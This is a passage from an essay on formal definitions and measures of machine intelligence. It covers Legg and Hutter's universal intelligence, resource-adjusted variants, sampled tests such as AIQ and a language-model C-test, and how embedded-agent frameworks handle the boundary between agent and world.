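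Yudkowsky answered that we shouldn't confuse how difficult a problem feels with the optimization power used to solve it. The first problem seems easy because we immediately think of a short program for it. Legg wasn't satisfied, because Yudkowsky had offered the number of bits as a measure of a mind's power, and a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could reach a huge number. Dividing by resources makes this worse, because such an algorithm uses so few resources.

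The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that "dividing by the resources used" makes little sense, and suggested borrowing the production function from economics, which describes how output depends on each input. Yudkowsky conceded that the division was handwaving. For example, one mind might achieve 40 bits with a trillion operations and another 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but the second may be much better designed. It is also unclear how to add memory to processing time. He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. Many pairs of minds would then have no ranking, perhaps including a human and a look-up table that gives better answers but uses vastly more memory.

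Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, puts the division into a formula much like Legg and Hutter's. His *efficient pragmatic general intelligence* adds up an agent's achievements over environments and goals, using weights that the tester chooses. His later paper *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) gives the details. A single number Q stands for all the memory, time and energy that the agent uses on a goal. If Q varies from one attempt to the next, the formula divides by each possible value of Q and averages the results. Leaving out the choice of time periods, each environment and goal contributes

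weight × expected achievement × average of 1/Q

Dividing by resources separately in each environment can favour agents that do almost nothing. Suppose that in some environment a thoughtful agent achieves 0.9 with 100 units of resources, while an idle one achieves 0.1 with 1 unit. The thoughtful agent contributes 0.009 and the idle one 0.1, more than ten times as much. Environments that give the full reward whatever the agent does have no effect on the ranking under Υ, but with this division they favour the agent that uses the fewest resources. Goertzel's later paper also mentions treating achievement and the use of time, memory and energy as separate objectives to balance, which may avoid this problem.

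A look-up table's score depends on what Q includes. If Q includes the memory that holds the whole table, as the paper's remarks on memory suggest, the score is close to zero. If Q includes only the work done to find an answer, the table scores very well, because an agent can find an entry in a sorted table of 10³⁰ entries in about 100 steps.

Perrier inverts the ratio and divides a system's electrical power consumption by its intelligence. The result is the system's *watts per intelligence*, and lower is better. To measure intelligence, he replaces Legg and Hutter's incomputable sum with a score that adds up performance on a finite list of tasks, weighted by difficulty. A system that scores 0.6 while using 30 watts needs 50 watts per unit of intelligence, while one that scores 0.9 using 450 watts needs 500. Perrier expects the same neural network to do best on a chip that imitates neurons,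 worse on a graphics processor and worst on an ordinary processor, because the ordinary processor wastes the most energy on moving data.

He also derives a lower limit on the energy required from the physical law that erasing a bit of information always releases some heat. The derivation assumes that a system's score can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of operations it can't undo. He justifies this by saying that planning and reasoning involve such operations. A look-up table doesn't fit this assumption well, because it could score highly without planning. Stored entries need not use power while nobody reads them, so a table might have very low watts per intelligence. Legg and Hutter could accept Perrier's ratio as a measure of efficiency. If the clever rat's small brain used less power than a human's, the rat would do better on this ratio without being any more intelligent.

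### Making the limits part of the definition

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which makes working under limits part of the definition. A complete look-up table is not intelligent by this definition, because it already has all the knowledge it needs and never adapts. Wang observes that most people wouldn't call an ordinary sorting or arithmetic program intelligent either, even though it is useful. But AIXI also seems not to meet the definition, because it has unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter would call this the wrong result, because AIXI outperforms every other agent on their measure and does adapt to what it observes.

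The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, comes closer to distinguishing skill from internal endowments. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, relative to its built-in knowledge and its experience. Two systems with the same skill can therefore differ in intelligence if one needed less practice or had less built in. A look-up table gets little credit, because its answers were built in and it can't acquire skills its entries don't cover. Ben's password and Carla's street plan would count as things they started with. Computing power would still give an agent an advantage to the extent that it helps the agent learn from fewer examples.

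Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, penalises stored answers directly. He defines the *intelligence density* of a system as

log₂ N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length in bits of everything needed to specify the system, including its data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. The idea has a predecessor in the statistician David Dowe's proposal, which Legg and Hutter mention, to require a machine in the Turing test to have a compressed representation of its subject.

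For Block's machine, Choi considers conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations, and each stored reply takes about 1,300 bits, so C is about 10⁴⁰³. The logarithm of N is only about 1,300, so the density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

But a small table can have a higher density than a general rule. Choi's table of single-digit multiplication has 100 entries of about 7 bits each and a density of about 0.01. If a program for multiplying numbers of any length took 7,000 bits (an invented figure), its density on single-digit problems would be only 0.001. Choi therefore looks mainly at what happens as the problems get larger. A table has to grow to cover longer numbers, and its density falls towards zero. The program stays the same length, so its density rises without limit, reaching about 0.95 for numbers with a thousand digits. Choi says that a system *knows*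 a subject if it can cover more and more of it without getting longer, and that otherwise it only memorises or computes.

This test gives the expected answer for Block's machine, but Legg and Hutter's objection about the rat applies to the density itself, since a system with the same outputs and a shorter description would be rated more intelligent. The density also penalises learned facts. Someone who memorises the presidents' dates adds perhaps 1,400 bits to C and hardly anything to the logarithm of N, so their density falls, while their Υ may rise very slightly.

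## Estimating the score for actual agents

Nobody can compute an agent's universal intelligence, but we can estimate it by testing the agent in a random sample of environments. Legg helped build the first test that follows the formula closely. Since then, researchers have applied the same theory to people and language models, using tests that follow the formula less closely.

### Turning the sum into a sample

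Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call their estimate the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They don't list environments and weight each one. Instead, they generate random programs bit by bit and use each program as an environment. A program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a plain average already has suitable weights:

AIQ(π) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

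Here N is the number of sampled programs, and Rᵢ is the total reward that policy π collects in a single trial with the i-th program.

Sampling also removes the need to know K, the length of the shortest program that computes an environment. Every program that computes the environment adds to its chance of being sampled, and the shortest adds the most, whether or not anyone has identified it.

Legg and Veness avoid the halting problem by discarding any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in one cycle, which leaves about 90% of the programs. They can't check whether a program's total reward stays below 1, so they let each reward range from −100 to 100 and run every trial for the same number of cycles, without discounting rewards.

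Legg and Veness based their reference machine on BF, a language with eight symbols, which move a pointer along a tape, change the numbers on it, read input, write output and form loops. They added a ninth that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. In each cycle, the program's input tape contains the agent's recent actions. The first symbol the program writes is the reward and the next is the observation.

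For example, the program `,..` reads an action and writes it out twice, first as the reward and then as the observation. Suppose it reads the latest action, and the five symbols, 0 to 4, correspond to evenly spaced rewards from −100 to 100. Action 4 then earns 100. But a random bit at the start of every program determines whether all its rewards are reversed, and in the reversed version action 4 earns −100. An agent that always plays 4 therefore averages zero over the two versions, and so does an agent that acts at random. An agent that takes the action with the highest average reward so far 90% of the time, and a random one otherwise, can earn about 90 per cycle in both versions once it has tried every action.

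Legg and Veness run every sampled program in both versions, which makes the estimate more precise. They also sample more heavily from the kinds of program on which an agent's results vary most, then correct the average for the uneven sampling. When they compare two agents, they can use the same programs for both, so neither gets an easier sample.

### What the Algorithmic IQ test found

Legg and Veness tested reinforcement learning agents of the time. The agent called Random chooses its actions at random. Freq ignores its observations and usually takes the action with the best average reward, but occasionally tries a random one. Q(0) uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. Q(λ) also gives earlier actions credit for a later reward, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI, learns a model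 of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

In trials of 100,000 cycles, Random scored zero and the other agents scored progressively higher, as expected, in this order: Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), MC-AIXI. Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples per test, except for MC-AIXI, which needs far more computation, and plotted the estimates with approximate 95% confidence intervals. Shorter trials lowered all the scores but changed only MC-AIXI's place in the order, because its more complex model takes longer to learn.

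The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness used 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, or had programs write the observation before the reward. These are small changes to a single machine, and they acknowledge that they tried no other. They expect a machine resembling the programming language Lisp, which makes lists easy to describe, to favour agents that are good with lists.

Legg and Veness also varied the resources of MC-AIXI, in trials of 50,000 cycles. Simulating more futures before each action consistently raised its AIQ, so in practice the same program can get a higher score by using more computation. Letting its model use more of the recent history helped up to a depth of 8 and then seemed to stop helping, though the confidence intervals were too wide to be sure. They suggest that a longer memory might help only in longer trials.

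*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems (2018)* repeated the test with the default settings and with different numbers of actions and observations. The scores of Freq, Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) closely matched the originals, but those of MC-AIXI, the agent most like AIXI, differed and so are the least certain.

### People against a learning table

A year before AIQ, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed a universal "anytime" test, meant for people, animals, robots and extraterrestrials. The tester can stop it at any time and get a score, which is more accurate the longer the test has run. Like AIQ, it uses a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness credit it with the idea that an agent acting at random should score zero.

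Javier Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo applied the test to Q-learning. In a related trial, Insa-Cabrera and his colleagues compared Q-learning with people, who did no better. According to Legg and Veness, the environments had 3, 6 or 9 states with random connections between them, and reward and punishment moved from state to state along a fixed random path. The researchers measured an environment's complexity by compressing its description with gzip, a file compression program.

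This result counted against the test because people can do far more than a program that fills in a table. If a test of general intelligence doesn't show that difference, its environments must leave out most of what people are better at. Legg and Veness suspect that these environments had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. They also object that the environments didn't come from a universal machine, so the trial departed from the Legg-Hutter measure.

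That objection defends the formula against this result, but people might do just as badly on AIQ. Legg and Veness looked at the programs they had sampled and found that those with fewer than five symbols were dull, while many with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible. Little in such worlds would resemble everyday life.

### A language model as the reference machine

In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test, in which the test-taker gives the next letter in a sequence, as in some ordinary intelligence tests. The difficulty of an item is based on the shortest program that produces the sequence on a very small machine. The designers rejected ambiguous sequences such as a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

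Finding the shortest programs took a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, establishing the complexity of a 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs. They don't consider the C-test a complete test of intelligence, because the examinee never has to explore, since its answers don't affect the sequence.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) revives the C-test with a language model as the reference machine. A program is a description in plain English, such as "the kings and queens of England", and the model runs it by writing out the sequence. The length of the description depends on how predictable it is. The model assigns a probability to each *token*, a word or part of a word, given the terms already shown, and a token with probability 1/8 adds 3 bits to the length.

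The difficulty also includes the time the model needs to run the description. If the three tokens of a description have probabilities of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/2, the description is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 bits long. If the model then uses 1,024 tokens to work out the sequence, this adds log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, for a total of 18. This sum of the length and the logarithm of the time is called *Levin complexity*. It fits the effort of finding a solution by search, which doubles with each extra bit of description, because there are twice as many candidates to try, and with each doubling of the running time, because each candidate takes twice as long to try.

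Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash composed 151 sequences, and 107 of them came out the same each time it ran their descriptions. Of those 107, 71 passed a check for ambiguity that used Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine. For 51 of the 71, Qwen could also produce the right continuation from some description. Twelve other models then had three attempts at each sequence and had to get all of the next five terms right. Their success rates on the 71 unambiguous sequences ranged from 8.5% for the tiny Qwen2.5-1.5B to 59.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

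Difficulty predicted success well. Across the 51 items that Qwen could continue, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79 (at −1, success would always fall as difficulty rose). Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which its estimated chance of success is 50%. For ten of the models, he could compare ability with an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and the rank correlation was 0.76. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated chance of success was below one third for items between 190 and 380 bits, though there are few items in this range. This suggests that a much weaker model can help set questions that a strong one usually fails.

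Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other reference machines, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning. The three machines ranked the twelve models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. Measured in bits, the models' abilities were about 1.46 times as high with Qwen3-8B as with Qwen3-14B, because the weaker machine needs longer descriptions. The difficulty of individual items depended more on the machine. With Qwen3-8B, only 32 items had a description the machine could run, and the correlation between their difficulty and success fell to −0.53.

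Each machine also has some advantage on its own test. On 28 items that Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning could both continue, each machine's own difficulty values predicted its successes and failures better than the other machine's values. The correlation was higher by 0.18 for Qwen and 0.07 for Phi. Hernández-Orallo therefore leaves the reference machines out of his ranking. All three reference machines are language models trained on human text, and two belong to the same family, so their agreement is little evidence about a very different machine, such as Hibbard's machine rigged for chess.

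Using a language model as the machine makes factual knowledge count for much more. On an ordinary machine, knowing the US presidents' dates adds almost nothing to Υ, but a few common words are enough to specify the dates to a language model that has learned them. A sequence of these dates would therefore be an easy item, and an examinee that didn't know them would fail it. Hernández-Orallo wants the test to reward knowledge as well as reasoning, though he recognises that its English text and mostly Western culture bias it.

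### Comparing language models with an exact answer

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) go back to a tiny machine with five instructions and list all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. This lets them calculate exactly what someone who prefers short programs should predict after any set of examples. They discard the programs that contradict the examples and add up the weights of the rest. If the three remaining programs have weights of 4, 2 and 1, and the first and third predict a 1, then the probability of a 1 is 5/7.

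The language models did two kinds of task. In one, they were given inputs and outputs of a hidden program and had to predict its output for a new input. In the other, they were given the start of an output and had to predict the next symbol, which could be 0, 1 or an end marker. Ozelim and Zenil scored the models by comparing their probabilities with the exact ones. A perfect match scores 1, the worst possible result scores 0, and choosing among the three symbols at random scores 1/2.

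Some models gave the right answer up to 92% of the time, yet 45 of the 46 models with usable probabilities scored below 1/2. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, got 86% of the answers right but scored 0.33. The models also learned slowly, averaging 62% correct after eight examples, while the exact method reached 98% after four. With further examples, the models lost one correct answer for every two they gained, while the exact method lost one for every nine and always recovered it.

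The score measures how close a model's predictions are to those of one particular prior, so a low score doesn't show that the model reasons badly. The prompt mentions a fixed program but not the machine or the preference for short programs, so a model could reasonably make different predictions. Ozelim and Zenil also selected tasks to balance the lengths of the outputs. As a result, even the exact method predicted the next symbol worse than random typing did, with an average loss of 2.65 bits against 1.59.

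Ozelim and Zenil state that the scores and rankings depend on this prior and may differ on another machine. Raising the limit on program length from 6 to 13 hardly changed the ranking in the task with inputs and outputs, but the machine stayed the same. They prove a weaker result for other machines. A predictor that follows Bayes' rule and gives the true program an initial weight of 1/1,024 can lose at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits over a sequence of any length. The models lost more than 10 bits in 86.7% of nearly 24,000 trials. But the sequences ended after at most nine predictions, so the models might still be following Bayes' rule with a prior that gives the true programs much less weight.

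### Same start, same memory, same computing power

We can find out which advantages a test score reflects by checking whether all the agents start from the same external situation, whether the tester resets their memories, and whether their computing budgets are fixed.

| Test | Same external start? | Memory reset? | Computing budget fixed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic IQ | Yes | Yes, for every trial | No, only the environment has a limit |
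| Anytime test, people against Q-learning | Yes, within the test | Not for people | No |
| C-test with language models | Yes, the same sequences and instructions | Only between prompts, since training remains | No, the token limits differ |
| Comparison with exact predictions | Yes, apart from formatting | Only between prompts, since training remains | No, though most models had to answer without reasoning at length |

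Like Υ, these tests don't count money an agent already has. A billionaire in the trial against Q-learning would have had no way to spend it. Internal endowments do affect the scores, but how much depends on the test.

In the AIQ test, agents start each trial with no memory of earlier ones, but most have knowledge of the test built into their settings, because Legg and Veness tried many settings for them and reported the ones that scored best. Agents could also compute for as long as they needed, so AIQ reflects a combination of method, settings and computing power.

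In the trial with people, the human participants had more memory and computing power than Q-learning. They also had a lifetime of experience, while Q-learning started with an empty table. They still did no better, which suggests that these advantages were almost useless in the trial's environments.

In the C-test, the two smallest models could use 2,048 tokens per answer, and others 8,000 or 16,000. GPT-5 nano had 8,000 and ran out before answering in 73 of its 213 attempts. On average, it got 41% of the terms right before its first mistake, or 62% if we leave those attempts out. Doubling the limit for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 hardly changed how often it ran out. Hernández-Orallo concludes that the examinee is a model together with its token budget. The examinee can also include a second model, since another model answered when Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question. This seems to have happened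 for about two fifths of Fable's replies.

Ozelim and Zenil's models ranged from 0.8 billion to 675 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger models gave more right answers, but their probabilities were not detectably closer to the exact ones. The closeness score therefore mainly reflects another endowment, the expectations about programs that a model acquired in training.

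Money can still affect these results if someone spends it on the agent. Among seventeen commercial models, those that cost more to run tended to give more right answers, with a rank correlation of 0.51. This resembles Ben spending his gift on lessons, except that the developer or user pays for the model's higher score.

A model's answers also depend on the software that runs it. Ozelim and Zenil tested one of Google's Gemma models on their own computers and through Google's service, with identical parameters and prompts. Only 18% of the answers were the same, and the model was right 47% of the time on their computers but 18% through the service. By Legg and Hutter's definition, the two setups are different agents because they respond differently to the same history.

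## Deciding what belongs to the agent and what to the world

A bank balance lies outside its owner, so the test with the billion dollars gave a clear answer. MichaelA's better objection was about strength and charisma. We naturally describe these as properties of a person, and both help people reach their goals in a wide range of situations.

MichaelA considered adding to the definition a statement that strength and charisma are part of the state of the world, and thought this might exclude everything except intelligence. But MichaelA saw no obvious reason why they should belong to the environment any more than intelligence does. In humans, all three are features of the physical body, unless mind and body are separate substances, as dualists believe.

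The commenter replied that an algorithm can have social skills but not physical strength. On this view, strength is a fact about the environment. The commenter thought this especially true in Legg and Hutter's "dualistic" formalism, but admitted that the boundary between agent and environment "gets fuzzier" for an *embedded agent*, one that is physically part of the environment it acts on.

The reply works well for a program that a tester can copy from one robot to another, but less well for people, since nobody can move a person's algorithm into a different body. The formula doesn't specify where the agent ends and the world begins. According to *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), also by Legg and Hutter, the definition doesn't restrict an agent's internal workings. The agent only has to produce output and receive input that includes a reward. Several parts of a person could meet this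 condition. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) claims that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and cites a 2019 result by Jiang that the optimal policy can depend on which boundary we choose.

### Three boundaries around one person

Suppose Fiona moves pianos for a living. She is strong, her customers like her, she keeps a notebook of every staircase she has measured, and she rents a computer that plans her routes. We can define the agent as her decision rule, her brain or her whole body.

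Her decision rule is the algorithm that turns what she perceives into choices, including any skills and knowledge built into it. The tissue that runs the algorithm is not part of the rule. If we draw the boundary around her brain, the actions are the nerve signals that leave it, and her muscles are part of the environment. If we draw it around her body, the actions are the forces she exerts and the sounds she makes.

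| Advantage | Decision rule | Brain | Whole body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength | World | World | Agent |
| Charisma: knowing what to say | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Charisma: a pleasant face and voice | World | World | Agent |
| A quick brain | World | Agent | Agent |
| The notebook | World | World | World |
| The rented computer | World | World | World |

An advantage can affect the score only if it is on the agent's side of the boundary. For example, suppose Fiona has a twin, Grace, whose brain sends exactly the same signals but whose muscles are weak after an illness. Either brain gets an expected reward of 0.9 in a world that supplies a strong body and 0.3 in one that supplies a weak body. If we draw the boundary around the brain, both twins face both worlds and have equal scores. If we draw it around the body, each twin brings her own muscles to every world, and Fiona gets 0.9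 where Grace gets 0.3.

All agents must share one set of actions, so the set has to include a push of 800 newtons even though Grace can't manage one. Her limited strength becomes part of her policy, which never includes that push. The formula therefore gives a weak person the same score as a strong person who always pushes gently. Strength gives a person more actions to choose from, which can't lower the best score available but doesn't help someone who chooses badly.

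Of the advantages in the table, only a quick brain counts differently under the first two boundaries. If the agent is the rule alone, Fiona's score depends on the answer her rule would eventually reach, however long that takes. If the agent is her brain, staying silent while she thinks is also an action, so slow thinking can reduce her reward.

Fiona's charisma has several parts. Her knowledge of what to say is in her decision rule, her voice is in her body, and her good reputation is in other people's heads, which is outside all three boundaries.

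Fiona's notebook is also outside the agent, so losing it doesn't change her score, though memorising it might. Some theories of mind would draw a wider boundary. One is *enactivism*, the view that mind, body and environment are inseparable, which Bennett (2023) adopts in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*. On this view, someone who solves a mathematical problem with pen and paper does some of the thinking with the pen and paper. If we count the notebook as part of the agent, Fiona's notes are knowledge, just as Carla's memorised street plan is.

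We could count the rented computer as part of the agent for the same reason. Fiona's score would then include the computer's route planning, but the score would fall as soon as she missed a payment.

The formula fits the narrowest boundary best. Legg and Hutter count the reward as part of the environment, even though in people the body produces it. So whatever produces the reward must be outside the boundary, even if it is in the brain. This supports the commenter's answer about strength as a choice about how to model people, but it doesn't show that strength is less a part of Fiona than her intelligence is.

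### When money buys a better policy

Once we decide whether strength belongs to the agent or to the world, we can apply the formula as before. But choosing a boundary isn't enough when something in the world changes the agent. For example, money can be used to buy the agent more computation.

This possibility has practical relevance for AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-authored, lists the ability to move to a more powerful computer, perhaps while running, among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. It also describes algorithms that approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computation, though the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each further gain.

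The factor-finding program from earlier runs on a machine that can try about 1,000 divisors before it has to answer. A seller offers to move it to a machine that can try a million. The program pays, receives a receipt, and is then asked for a factor of 999,962,000,357. The smallest factor above 1 is 999,979, so the program can find it on the new machine but not on the old one.

A crook could send the same receipt as an honest seller but leave the program where it was. The program would have the same history in both worlds: an offer, a payment, a receipt and a twelve-digit number. It would answer 999,979 in the honest seller's world but run out of time in the crook's.

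No policy can describe this behaviour, because a policy π gives one set of action probabilities for each history, and here the same history leads to two different actions. We could write a policy that answers correctly after every receipt, but it would also answer correctly in the crook's world, where the program can't. In the formula, an environment affects what an agent does only by sending it perceptions, so it can't replace the agent's policy.

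Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, make the same point about AIXI. Nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, although its actions adapt to what it perceives. They compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) objects that the environment's rule is also given in advance, so the agent in this framework can only discover how the environment behaves and respond to it.

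We can fit the purchase into the formula in two ways, and both have drawbacks. We can draw the boundary around the program alone and credit it with the answers it would reach given unlimited time. The purchase then makes no difference to the score, but neither does anything else about the program's speed. Or we can treat the new machine as a tool in the environment that takes numbers from the agent and returns their factors. Every agent then gets the same offer from the same seller, and agents with the good sense to accept it score higher. This second approach works for Fiona's route planner, but it works badly when the seller switches off the old machine and runs the whole program on the new one, because nothing physical is then left on the agent's side.

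Drugs, sleep and head injuries raise the same difficulty for people, because they change how a brain responds as well as what it perceives. To represent such cases, a measure has to treat the agent as part of the world.

### Letting the world run the agent

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) propose what they call the first formal measure of intelligence for fully embedded agents. To reach it, they start with an agent that has a fixed number of computing steps and bits of memory, and that chooses both an action and its own next policy in every cycle. They then move the agent's code and memory into the environment, so the agent can only propose its next policy and the environment determines the actual one. Finally, they let the environment do the computing as well, so the agent has only as much computing power as the environment provides.

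Once the environment runs everything, actions and observations no longer need separate symbols. Let πₜ stand for the complete contents of the agent's memory at time t, both code and data. The value of a sequence of such contents is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over every possible πₜ

Here ρ is the probability that the world turns the agent into πₜ next, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and the γₜ are time weights that add up to 1. An initial program's score is V(π₁). Orseau and Ring limit the length of π₁ to the number of bits its programmers are prepared to write, but after the first step the agent can grow as large as the world allows.

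The score averages over everything that could happen to the initial program. Orseau and Ring suggest taking ρ to be a universal mixture of environments, biased by what we know about our world. They would also accept an accurate model of the real world, though they think expecting one is arguably unrealistic.

The two sellers are no longer a problem, because delivery and fraud are both things that may happen to the program. Suppose the seller is honest with probability 0.8, and the program can expect a reward of 0.9 after an upgrade and 0.3 after being cheated. The expected reward from buying is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the expected reward without buying is 0.5, a program that buys scores higher than one that doesn't.

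Orseau and Ring don't discuss wealth, but we can infer how their measure would treat it. If every initial program starts in the same surroundings, or the same mixture of surroundings, then any money there is available to all of them and gives none an advantage. A program gets credit for turning money into better hardware, but not for starting out rich. If we instead use a separate ρ for each agent, based on its actual surroundings, a rich agent scores higher than a poor one with the same code. Extra hardware in the surroundings works the same way as money. The same choice between shared and individual weights arose for the universal prior.

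Under Υ, a bank can't open its vault only for Ben, because it can recognise him only by what he does. But an environment that contains an agent's code can read it, even when agents share the same surroundings. Orseau and Ring note that for every agent there is then an environment that never rewards that agent and always fully rewards every other. Two programs that behave identically but differ in one unused line of code can therefore have different scores, so the proof that equal policies have equal scores no longer holds. A program with the key to a digital wallet in its first few hundred bits could be richer from the start, and the measure would count that wealth.

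The measure also doesn't specify where the agent's boundary lies later on. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and its utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Stray patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy the heart, so a good initial square learns to avoid them. The agent may move away from its original cells, and the line between it and the rest of the grid may soon blur or vanish. The utility could even depend on the number of live cells in the whole grid, in which case there is no separate place for possessions.

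This generality is also the main complaint about the measure. Wyeth and Hutter think it captures all the problems of embeddedness but makes so few assumptions that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring themselves say we greatly lack insight into ρ. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) also treats an agent as a computation that its environment simulates, and it uses the environment itself as the reference machine for measuring complexity. This gives a principled choice of machine for each world, but not a way to choose the world.

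### Scoring the program in a machine

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy also found Orseau and Ring's framework too general without constraints on ρ, and proposed some in the forum post *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*. Kosoy calls the difficulty with Legg and Hutter's agent the duality problem, or anvil problem, because the agent is unbreakable, and even dropping an anvil on its computer would not change how it acts.

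Kosoy describes a universe as a sequence of states and starts with a tentative model of how the states change. The model might cover the workings of a particular computer, or much of known physics. The score then uses a *quasi-Solomonoff distribution*, which is roughly the universal prior after a period of observations in which the universe behaved as the model predicts. The agent is a property of the universe's state at the end of this period, such as part of a computer's memory containing a particular program. Its score is the expected utility of the universe, given that the state has this property.

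We can understand "given" in two ways, which have different consequences for money. Under *evidential decision theory*, finding the program in the memory is evidence about the rest of the universe. Under *causal decision theory*, we imagine that a miracle puts the program there whatever happened before, so its presence is not evidence about the past.

Suppose two programs behave identically, and each has an expected utility of 0.8 in a rich laboratory and 0.4 in a poor one. The two kinds of laboratory are equally likely in advance. The first program contains a comment line that rich laboratories tend to add, so 90% of its copies are in rich laboratories, while 90% of the second program's copies are in poor ones.

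| Program | Evidential score | Causal score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, mostly found in rich laboratories | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Second, mostly found in poor laboratories | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Kosoy says that the evidential version gives more weight to universes in which the program is likely. Kosoy doesn't discuss wealth, but this suggests that the evidential version counts money that usually accompanies a program, even if the program did nothing to earn it, and that the causal version doesn't. When comparing programs for the same machine, both versions leave out the processor and the owner's bank account. Both would include these if we defined the agent as a larger part of the universe's state.

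Kosoy isn't satisfied with either version. The causal one favours agents that do badly when another agent has predicted their choices and prepared rewards accordingly. Kosoy's third version uses a predictor that is given the physics of the universe but has limited time to calculate. It measures how much the predictor's estimate of utility improves when the predictor is also given the program the machine contains. With very little time the predictor can't use this information, and with plenty of time it can work out the program without being given it, so the gain is largest somewhere in between. Kosoy doubts that comparing this gain between programs makes sense, and uses it only to define which agents are maximally intelligent. This version therefore can't rank a rich agent above or below a poor one.

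### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* starts with an agent whose world contains other agents trying to predict it. Such an agent needs to think of itself as part of that world, so the paper replaces environments with *universes*, which give the probabilities of the agent's actions as well as its perceptions. Simpler universes get more weight.

The direct way of doing this can fail even in very simple worlds. Wyeth and Hutter apply a single universal distribution to actions and perceptions together, and consider a world in which each perception repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the resulting predictor never reliably learns this pattern. Those sequences are incomputable and chosen to cause failure, and the agent itself might never produce one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids the problem by using a wider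 class of universes, including some that contain the idealised agent itself.

The paper defines an ideal way to act, the *embedded best response*, and doesn't offer a score for ranking agents. But the quantity that the best response maximises could serve as one. It is a policy's expected discounted reward when each history has the probability

product of π(action | history so far) × ρ(perception | history so far, action)

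where ρ is the weighted average over universes. The factors are of the same two kinds as in Legg and Hutter's formula, and ρ is the same for every agent. So we can infer that two agents with the same policy would still have the same score when we start from the empty history, however rich either of them is.

The score could nevertheless reward an agent for acting as if it were rich, because its own actions count as evidence about its universe. Suppose a rich and a poor universe are equally likely, and the agent orders a private jet with probability 0.9 in the rich one and 0.1 in the poor one. Ordering gives a reward of 0.8 if the agent is rich and nothing if it is poor, while not ordering gives 0.5 either way. At even odds, ordering would be worth 0.4. But placing the order raises the probability of the rich universe to 0.9, which makes ordering worth 0.72. By this reasoning, the agent should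 order the jet, and a poor agent with the same policy gets the same credit.

This kind of evidence matters more for cooperation. When two copies of an agent each choose between cooperating and betraying the other, one copy's choice to cooperate is evidence that the other will too. The paper proves that simple universes tend to contain similar agents, so this reasoning follows from the preference for simplicity.

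Genewein and colleagues cite this work as having addressed AIXI's inability to regard itself as part of its environment, but it doesn't address buying computation. In an appendix, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* sets aside the possibility that the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy. One universe could describe the honest seller and another the crook, since each universe gives its own probabilities for the agent's later actions. But to find the best response, we replace those probabilities with a single policy, which again has only one entry for each history.

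More idealised computing power wouldn't help. Reflective AIXI is an earlier version of AIXI that can reason about agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how this agent treats recursive self-improvement, because its computation is unbounded. An agent with unlimited computation has no reason to buy more of it.

### Giving up the line between software and hardware

Bennett thinks the problem starts when we credit software with intelligence. Software does nothing until hardware runs it, and what it does depends on the hardware. Bennett calls the habit of ignoring this *computational dualism*, after René Descartes, who believed that an immaterial mind controls the body. The later paper *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) says that a software agent's performance is subjective, because its behaviour depends on the hardware that interprets it.

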